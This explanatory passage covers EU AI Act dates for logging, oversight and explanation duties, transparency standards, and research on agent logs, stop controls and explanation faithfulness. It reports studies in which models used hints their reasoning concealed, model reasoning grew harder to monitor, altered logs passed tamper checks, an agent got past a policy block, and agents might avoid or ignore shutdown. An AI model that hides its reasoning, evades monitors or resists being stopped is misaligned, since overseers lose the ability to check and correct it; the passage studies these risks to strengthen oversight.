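Most of these duties do not apply yet. In 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act to tie the start of the rules for high-risk systems to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of up to 16 months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, set fixed dates instead. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started.

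| Duty | Systems listed by use (Annex III) | Systems in regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keeping logs for six months (19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Information for deployers (13) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Oversight and stopping (14) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation to the person affected (86) | 2 August 2026, but see below | No such right |
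| Telling users that they are dealing with AI (50) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The wording of the logging and oversight articles did not change, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the duties were delayed by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The Commission may also limit some duties for these products, including logging and oversight, where other EU law already protects people at least as well.

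A system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation applies this rule to each type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a credit-scoring model in November 2027 can keep selling that model without a stop procedure or logs. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that already uses a welfare algorithm like Rotterdam's could wait almost four more years.

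It is less clear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation today. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), told consumers they would have this right from 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not change that date. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article defining those systems now applies only from December 2027. An applicant refused credit could argue that Annex III already describes credit scoring clearly enough for the right to apply. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and that the rule on older systems exempts its model anyway. The bank seems to have the better argument, although the applicant may still have rights under data protection law.

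Lawmakers gave the lateness of harmonised standards as a main reason for the delay. These European standards translate a law's general requirements into technical ones. A company that follows them benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it has met the requirements the standards cover. Work on the AI standards was continuing in mid-2026, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates no longer depend on when the standards appear. Until they appear, a provider has to decide for itself how much logging makes a system traceable enough and what counts as a safe state.

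### Voluntary frameworks and technical standards

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with validity, safety, security, privacy and fairness. In NIST's terms, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what that means for the user. Under the framework, organisations should also decide who may override or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The framework sets no risk thresholds, so two companies that follow it can tolerate very different risks.

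A NIST report of 2021 sets out four principles of explainable AI:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

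NIST treats an explanation's accuracy, which this reference calls faithfulness, separately from whether the explanation is meaningful. The EU's right to an explanation does not make this distinction. A court might well decide that a false explanation is not meaningful, but the article contains no method for checking whether an explanation is accurate.

Standard 7001, published by the engineering association IEEE and dated 2021, grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a manual that explains how the system works is enough for level 1, and interactive training material is enough for level 2. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. A level 5 system explains its behaviour continuously and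 adapts the explanation to the user. One system could score 4 for users and 1 for investigators, a difference that simply calling it "transparent" would hide. The levels describe the kind of explanation people can get but give little indication of whether they understand it.

Alan Winfield, who led the work on that standard, and Marina Jirotka had argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store what the sensors detect and relevant data about the machine's internal state. If a care robot knocked someone over, investigators could find out whether it had failed to detect the person or had detected them and moved anyway. Winfield and Jirotka thought such systems would be unlikely to win public trust without this.

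Airline passengers never read flight recorders, and most could not interpret them. If recorders contribute to passengers' trust, it is probably because investigators use the data to establish the causes of accidents, manufacturers and airlines correct the faults, and flying gets safer. The ethical black box therefore needs an investigator with the authority to examine its data, so it fits Knowles and Richards's argument about institutions better than the view that users trust a system because they can see how it works.

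The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published several relevant documents, which differ a good deal in what they ask for:

- *TR 24028* (2020) is a technical report. It surveys ways to establish trust in AI through transparency, explainability and controllability, among other things, and contains no requirements for a company to meet.
- *TS 8200* (2024) concerns the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how people can observe a system's state and change it, how control passes between machine and person, and how to verify that this works.
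- *24970* is a project on the logging of events in AI systems.
- *42001* (2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures with which it governs its use of AI.

An auditor can certify a company against 42001, but the certificate covers the company's procedures. It does not show that a particular product's explanations are accurate or that the product stops safely, and it does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

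ISO defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", according to *Exploring the landscape of trustworthy artificial intelligence*. The word "verifiable" explains why records matter so much in these documents. However, the definition also depends on what stakeholders expect, so a poor booking agent can count as trustworthy if its customers expect very little and it verifiably delivers that.

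### What the rules would mean for the travel agent

The AI Act would not require the travel company to give its booking agent a log, an explanation or a stop button. Travel is not among the Annex III areas that Legal 500 describes, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the amendments added no new high-risk use. The amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies that an assessment body is competent to examine. Since August 2026 the company has had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. Data protection, payment and consumer law also apply, as they would to a website without AI.

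The classification depends more on how a system is used than on its technology. If the company let customers pay for the trip to Oslo in instalments and used an AI system to assess their creditworthiness, that system would be high-risk from December 2027, but the agent that spends the customer's €900 would still not be high-risk.

A company could apply the requirements voluntarily. A record that served the purposes in Article 12 would include the searches, offers, instructions and payments mentioned earlier, as well as the cancellation terms as the hotel displayed them, the software version, any errors such as a page failing to load, and each approval the customer gave. The provider could then count the bookings that broke an instruction and check whether their share rose after an update. The provider should not need to copy the customer's passport number into the log.

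The six-month minimum might be too short for this record. A customer who books in January for a trip in August may not find out about the cancellation fee until August, when the company could already have deleted the record. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a travel company should keep its logs at least until the trip is over and the time for complaints has passed.

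An *explanation* that met NIST's principles would come before the payment. In the earlier example, the agent would have to give the airline page's failure to load as its reason and say that it does not know whether a later flight would have been cheaper. To reach IEEE's level 4 for users, it would also have to answer questions such as which flight it would choose if the budget were €1,000. An explanation of the kind the AI Act grants to affected people would contain much less, and might state only that an AI system chose the flight and that price and arrival time were the main factors.

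The *stop control* is the hardest to specify. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 22 AI agents, points out that someone has to decide what happens to actions already in progress. The agent might abort at once, finish the current step, or undo what it has done. If the customer presses stop while a payment is going through, aborting at once could leave it unclear whether the airline has been paid. It may be safer to wait two seconds for the confirmation, halt before the hotel booking, and tell the customer the deadline for cancelling the flight. If the airline gives no refund, no stop control can get the money back, so the pause for approval before payment matters more.

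Feng and colleagues also describe a "watch mode", in which the user must directly supervise the agent during sensitive tasks such as payments, though they add that the user may still not pay attention. They recommend that lawmakers begin with features that companies have little reason to build unless required to. Many developers already show users an agent's steps, since this makes the product easier to use. A travel company probably has less reason to let customers undo bookings, or to keep records that would help them claim refunds.

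The Act's oversight rules would suit this agent badly in any case. They assume that a deployer assigns oversight to someone with training and authority, as an airline could for its rebooking agent. But someone booking their own holiday is not a deployer under the Act, has no training in oversight and may have no interest in it.

### From conformity to trust

A company that meets a standard has shown, at most, that its system has the features the standard describes. For those features to lead to trust, they must also work in practice, which technical tests can examine. People must know that the features exist, or at least that someone else checks them. This knowledge must then change how willing they are to depend on the system, preferably more for good systems than for bad ones. A conformity assessment provides no evidence about what people know or how they respond.

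The number of frameworks that call for explainability does not show that it creates trust. *Exploring the landscape of trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives from 70 countries, and cites a review of over 100 frameworks and tools that found them concentrated on a few concerns, including explainability and accountability. But the people who write these documents read the earlier ones. For example, the EU's stop button appeared in the expert group's checklist years before it became law. If the 2019 guidelines were wrong about users' trust, later documents could have repeated the mistake.

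Making a feature compulsory also changes what people can infer from it. In the earlier example based on Spence's model, only the sound maker opened its records, at a cost of 2, because they would have cost the unsound one 10 and trust was worth only 6. Now suppose that the law requires both to keep records, but that only inspectors may see them. The unsound maker pays 2 for storage and staff, like the sound one, and pays the other 8 only if an inspection exposes its failures. If inspectors examine a share *p* of makers, its average profit is

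6 − 2 − 8*p* = 4 − 8*p*.

It will leave the market only if inspectors examine more than half of all makers. If they examine fewer, both makers stay and comply with the rule on records, so customers learn nothing from a maker's compliance. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, and higher fines would lower it, but a duty to keep records informs customers only to the extent that someone enforces it.

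Knowles and Richards would expect the law to create public trust in a different way, as people see that rules exist and that authorities withdraw harmful systems. The duties on logging and oversight have not yet had a chance to build trust this way. Europeans' opinions of AI in December 2026 are therefore not evidence about how those duties work, although the announcement of the law could already have affected those opinions.

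The rule on older systems may let researchers test whether these duties affect reliance and trust. From December 2027, some banks will use new credit models that must have logs and a stop procedure, while others will keep using exempt older ones. Researchers could compare how often loan officers follow wrong recommendations from each kind of model, and whether applicants trust the banks differently. They would have to allow for other differences, since a developer that rushed its model to market to avoid the rules may also have been careless in other ways. Many applicants will probably not know which kind of model assessed them. If so, the duties could still improve the officers' reliance but could hardly affect the applicants' trust unless the bank advertised its compliance, in which case applicants might be responding to the advertised compliance as they would to a label.

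Officials sometimes justify the requirements by their effect on trust even when they have a better reason. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) tells Austrian companies that high legal and ethical standards can strengthen consumers' trust in them and in AI generally. It also says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, which is a reason to require explanations whether or not they increase trust. For example, an applicant who learns that a bank refused a loan because of an outdated record can have the record corrected, but may reasonably trust the bank less than before.

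## Tests of whether explanations, records and stop controls work

Trust in a log or a stop button is warranted only if the log is accurate and the button works. Engineers can test both without asking users. In recent tests, pausing an AI agent has been easier than undoing its actions, and explanations and logs have often left out important information.

### Dividing a score among its causes

A common way to explain a credit score is feature attribution, which gives each input, such as income or debt, a number for how far it raised or lowered the score. One widely used method relies on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score changes with each, and averages these changes over every possible order. For feature *i*, the value is

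φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of features, the sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when it uses only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose that a loan model gives an applicant 50 points when it uses no features, 70 when it uses only income, 40 when it uses only debt, and 56 when it uses both. There are two possible orders:

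| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 70 − 50 = +20 | 56 − 70 = −14 |
| Debt first | 56 − 40 = +16 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average | +18 | −12 |

The +18 for income and the −12 for debt add up to the 6-point difference between the starting score of 50 and the applicant's actual score of 56. The formula guarantees that the values add up to the difference between the starting and actual scores for every applicant.

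The result depends on what "using no features" means. A model built to read a debt figure cannot run without one, so the software usually substitutes other people's debts and averages the resulting scores. The 50 points are the average for a comparison group that somebody chose. The same income may count in this person's favour if the group is all applicants, but against them if it is people whose loans the bank approved. The substitution can also create unlikely combinations, such as a student with a large mortgage, for which the model's scores may mean little. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so the software often evaluates only a sample.

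Applicants can also misread a correct attribution. If the bank lends at 69 points, an applicant who scored 56 and sees "debt: −12" might add 12, get 68, and conclude that reducing the debt to a typical level would not be enough. With typical debt, the model would actually give about 70, its score when it uses only income. The −12 is an average over the two orders in which income and debt can be added, and only the order that adds income first measures the change the applicant wants to know.

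To test whether an attribution is faithful, researchers can replace the features it ranks highest and check whether the model's score moves more than when they replace other features. They can also train a model to rely on a chosen feature, such as the applicant's postcode, and see whether the explanation reveals it.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, doubt that such repairs can save explainable AI. They criticise explanations produced after the fact, by a simpler second model or by importance scores, to win users' trust. They argue that if the second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no separate explanation. They conclude that an explanation of this kind is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They propose that qualified experts instead verify a system's predictions against established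 knowledge and real outcomes. Users would then have extrinsic rather than intrinsic grounds for trust, in Jacovi and colleagues' terms.

The argument seems too strong, because an explanation can be accurate about one decision without reproducing the entire model. The statement that this applicant would have scored 70 with a typical debt leaves out nearly everything about the model, but anyone who can run the model can check it, though the applicant usually can't. Afroogh and colleagues do not dispute that attributions help developers find faults, and developers are also best placed to check the attributions.

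### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates these steps as text, so they may omit some of what influenced the answer, even though they read like a record of how the model reached it.

To test whether a model's explanations are faithful, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) dates this line of work to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that suggestions from a supposed expert and similar biases swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured how often reasoning models acknowledged hints that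 had changed their answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a hint given in words changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's size hardly predicted its rate. The kind of hint and the method of scoring made a large difference:

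| Hint | Acknowledged, according to one AI judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

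The single judge, a Claude model, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method accepted any phrase that matched its keywords and sent only the remaining cases to the panel. Reasoning that mentions the professor's opinion, dismisses it but still reaches the professor's answer could pass one check and fail the other. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the test by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. These rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one test, but advertising a model as "75% faithful" would convey little.

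Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words referring to the hint but the answer did not. Only 32.4% had such words in both. In most of these cases, a product that hides the reasoning and shows a short justification would have concealed the hint from its users.

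AI agents add a difficulty, because much of what influences them comes from files, web pages and messages that they retrieve. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. All 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to tailor the answer when the information came from a tool rather than the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the preference.

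They also calculated how often an answer followed the preference without any such record:

share tailored silently = share that follows the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

For example, suppose that half of all answers follow the preference. If the reasoning records the decision in 80% of those answers, 10% of all answers are tailored without a record of it. If the reasoning records it in only 20%, 40% of all answers are. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. The travel agent is exposed to this problem because it reads the user's mail. It might find an old complaint about one airline and drop that airline's flights, while its reasoning includes only price and arrival time.

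*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because every explanation leaves something out and an omission is not a false statement. The objection is weaker for the tests described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question but used one anyway. It also does not help the user whose airline disappeared from the list, because the reasoning omitted what the user would have wanted to correct.

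Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. In work that Young summarises, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite the corrupted steps, the model probably did not depend on them. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Even incomplete reasoning can help people catch misbehaviour, but this use has become less secure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The model could also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models too, though still legible. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*,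 point out that monitoring works only if

- the model needs to write out its reasoning for complex tasks,
- people can read it,
- it reflects what the model computed,
- the monitor recognises harmful behaviour in it, and
- it tells the monitor more than the model's actions alone would.

Davies and Bearman propose five indicators, one for each condition. The three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have reported all five between them, but none reports all five on its own. Davies and Bearman also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning, because nobody can repeat a developer's measurements without it.

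### What a log must contain

A log avoids some of these problems because it can record what an agent did without relying on the agent's account of why, but it must still contain the right facts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions an auditor needs to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

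Context can change the meaning of an action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and drafts an email. A policy check blocks the draft, so the agent changes the text, gets a person's approval and sends it. The log omits the block, the change and the approval. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a fact that no entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. If the travel agent's log shows the hotel booking but not the cancellation terms on the page, the log alone is not enough to determine who was at fault for the fee.

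Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a firm's claim that a person approves every external email. The auditor first makes the claim precise: in March, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm needed prior permission naming the recipient and the file. The auditor can consult the agent's own log, a server that issues permissions, and a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass. The invented records lead to different verdicts:

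- For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the file, so it complied.
- For another, the agent logged that the user clicked to confirm in its chat window, but the server's complete records contain no matching permission. This email broke the policy, which is enough to refute the firm's claim.
- For a third, the server's records for that hour are lost. Nobody can tell whether it complied.
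- The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log contains three. The agent may have sent the extra one, or a person may have used the same account.

One violation can refute the claim, but supporting it takes evidence that no email is missing. A useful approval for the trip to Oslo would name the hotel, the price and the cancellation terms, while a click on "OK" in the agent's window records only that someone clicked.

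### Making tampering detectable

Engineers commonly protect logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if anyone alters the data. In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry has a number *k* and a fingerprint

*h*(*k*) = *H*( *h*(*k* − 1), *k*, contents of entry *k* ),

where *H* is the function that computes fingerprints. If somebody changes the hotel price in entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 6, and a program that recomputes the chain finds the break. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint too. Operators can detect this if they have deposited a recent fingerprint somewhere that person cannot change it.

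Personal data need not stay in the log forever. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers fingerprints of the contents, so the operator can erase the contents and still verify the chain. A travel company could delete a passport number and keep proof of when the agent sent it to the hotel. The added delay can also be small. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action beforehand and making a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

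A hash chain shows that nobody has changed a log entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents by modifying the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. The modified harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model had never produced in 14 others. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check.

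They also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Logs can also have gaps when nobody has modified the software. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and logged neither event. This or a similar fault affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model, although the logs looked complete and contained nothing false.

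Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs and gave altered and original copies to AI examiners and to people. The best AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The logs were still useful for finding faults in the agents' work. The three AI examiners identified the problem an agent had dealt with in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, and in at most 17% when they saw only the finished code.

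Keeping a second record that the harness could not write to did work. This record captured the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing the two records caught 109 of 115 alterations. The false alarms on that set are hard to judge, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exceptions after seeing the logs. They then fixed the rules before making 84 more runs of the same tasks with another company's model. This time the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented entries raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs.

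These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, but the principle is easy to apply to travel booking. The hotel, airline and bank already keep records that the booking agent does not control, so an auditor can compare them with the agent's log and find any payment the log omits. An unlogged search would be harder to find, unless the company also recorded the agent's traffic from outside.

### Why a complete log may not show the cause

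Suppose the log accurately records every search, offer and payment. It shows that the agent saw 40 flights and bought the 6 a.m. one, but not which of the facts the agent had led to that choice. Nian and colleagues make the general point that a log records what each step did but not what the step relied on. If the log also contains the agent's written reasoning, it proves only that the agent wrote those words, which may not faithfully explain the choice.

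An investigator can look for the cause by running the agent again with one thing changed. In the earlier example, the page with the later flight had failed to load. The investigator could replay the task 20 times with the page missing and 20 times with it restored. If the agent picks the early flight 19 times without the page and twice with it, the failed page probably explains the choice. A single replay would prove little, since language models can respond differently to the same input. The investigator also needs the exact version of the model, its settings and the pages as they were that day, so a log meant to support such tests must record these as well as the agent's actions.

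Zhao notes that even a perfect record of an approval does not show what the person understood when giving it. Apart from the times, an overseer who approves 200 payments in ten minutes leaves the same entries as one who reads each of them.

### Pausing, undoing and compensating

A stop control can pause an agent so that it can resume later, or abort the task. It can also undo the agent's actions by restoring the earlier state, or compensate for an effect that cannot be erased, as when a traveller cancels a booking and gets a refund.

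In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people should have more options than an emergency stop. The driver of a self-parking car, for example, might pause it while children pass, take over the steering, or make it turn earlier to keep clear of a tree. The automatic system then resumes. Similarly, a user of the travel agent could lower the hotel budget halfway through without losing the flights it has already found.

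*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaskVM, which offers such controls for agents that operate ordinary apps by clicking and typing. The user can edit what should change and mark what must stay the same. A separate AI verifier then checks new screenshots, so the agent does not certify its own work.

When the user presses pause, TaskVM halts the agent at the end of the current step. Revisions are harder to handle when the model is still generating an action, so TaskVM numbers each version of the task and discards any proposed action that belongs to an old version. For example, if the user cuts the budget from €900 to €700 while the model is preparing to book an €850 package, TaskVM does not send the booking. Discarding proposals would not reverse a payment the agent had already made.

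Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks in simulated apps. It stayed within the pause and stop boundary in all 36, but restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials where this applied. Two comparison agents that used the same language model had no command for restoring an earlier state, so they did so in none of the 3 and 5 trials where it applied to them. TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of the 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for the other agents, but took more than twice as long as either.

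The samples are small. If the 36 tasks were independent, a perfect result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and 4 successes out of 6 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The uncertainty is probably larger because the tasks came from 12 families with three variants each. Yang and colleagues also ran a user study on how much control people felt they had, but this doesn't show whether the restore function worked.

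Undoing is harder than pausing because much of what an agent changes lies outside it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own information, which engineers can always roll back by deleting the recent part of its context, from the state of the world, which they can restore only in part. TaskVM sorts actions accordingly:

| Type of action | In general | On the trip to Oslo |
|---|---|---|
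| Reversible | The agent can restore the earlier state completely | Clearing a form before submitting it |
| Compensatable | A further action offsets the effect | Cancelling a hotel room for a refund |
| Irreversible | Nothing can restore the earlier state at a reasonable cost | Paying for a flight without a refund |

The middle category comes from databases. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the saga, which splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating operation. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations for the steps it has completed. Agents should leave irreversible steps until last where they can. If an agent buys a non-refundable €420 flight and then finds no hotel room, the user loses €420. If it first reserves a room with free cancellation and then finds the flight sold out, it can cancel the room at no cost. *A Five-Plane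 Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for actions that cannot be compensated, such as sending an email.

Compensation also depends on good records, since the agent needs the booking number to cancel the room. A language model can try to work out the necessary steps from its context, but it can then make the same kinds of errors as in the original task. Compensation is even harder when several agents work at once. If another agent has booked an airport transfer to match the flight, cancelling the flight leaves a useless transfer.

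Few researchers have worked on any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that run for long periods and found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

### Whether an agent has reason to accept being stopped

An agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then achieve the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the paper's model, the agent wants what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

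Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person judges perfectly, they allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent gains from the off switch because the person's decision tells it something it did not know.

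Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

Deferring beats switching off only while *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that is more confident in its plan will tolerate fewer mistakes. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so the agent should defer only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

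Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is perfectly rational, the agent never does better by disabling its off switch. It has a positive reason to keep the switch if it thinks its planned action could turn out either good or bad. They recommend building agents that are suitably uncertain about what people want. They also argue that agents should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the agent has and any pattern of human error.

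The reassuring result depends on the person knowing enough to judge the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the agent and the person information that the other lacks. Even an agent that helps a perfectly rational person then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, the travel agent may know that a suspiciously cheap hotel is genuine, while the user, who doesn't know this, would reasonably veto it. Explaining the price may not solve this, because Garber and colleagues found that allowing limited communication can make the agent defer less.

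All these results concern ideal agents that share the person's goals, and nobody can assume that a language model is one. In tests, models have not always complied with instructions to stop. A pause like TaskVM's is safer in this respect because a separate program halts the agent and discards its outdated actions, whether or not the model complies. This protection works only if the model cannot alter that program, so a test of a stop control should also check what the agent has permission to change.

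## Experiments on explanations

An explanation can be faithful and still mislead its reader, or make no difference to them. Researchers have tested whether explanations increase people's reported trust, make them follow a system's advice more often, and improve their decisions. On average, people report slightly more trust when a system gives explanations. In several experiments, explanations also made people follow advice more often, whether or not it was right. Explanations improve decisions much less reliably.

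### Reported trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. If every study had compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, this correlation would mean that their average trust differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in the body of the paper, where they count only correlations of 0.3 or more as moderate.

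The results also vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The spread they estimate implies that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0 to almost 0.4, so a designer who adds explanations to a particular product can't infer much from the average.

It is also unclear what the average measures. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires, while the other 30 used interviews or observation, which do not normally produce a correlation coefficient. Seventeen of the 90 studies were mainly about data governance and ethics. When the same people rate a system's explanations and their trust in it, those who already like the system may rate both highly, so the correlation does not necessarily mean that the explanations caused the trust. Atf and Lewis searched only for computer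 science papers that used the words "explainability" and "trust", and concentrated on non-generative AI, such as models that classify loan applications. Explanations in a chatbot's fluent prose may affect people differently from a bar chart of important features.

One project that Atf and Lewis describe suggests that who made a system can matter more to users' trust than explanations of how it works. Residents of a Vienna district helped develop a tool that showed them their personal carbon footprints. They appreciated the explanations of how it calculated the footprints, but these had little effect on whether they intended to use it. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit.

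In some recent experiments, people gave higher ratings of trust, confidence or understanding when an AI system's advice came with an explanation. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), people judged loan applications with an AI system's advice and rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, and 4.22 when participants could question the system. But there were only 15 participants across four conditions, so one or two people who gave high ratings could have produced much of the difference. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 participants adjusted the settings of a virtual egg-cooking machine using an AI system's recommendations. Explanations raised their confidence and understanding by about the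 same amount whether they came as a bar chart, rules or text.

### Following right and wrong advice

Lee and See argue that people match their trust to a machine's abilities when they can observe its process. If so, explanations should make people follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 320 paid participants. Each made 20 predictions about either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the prediction of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

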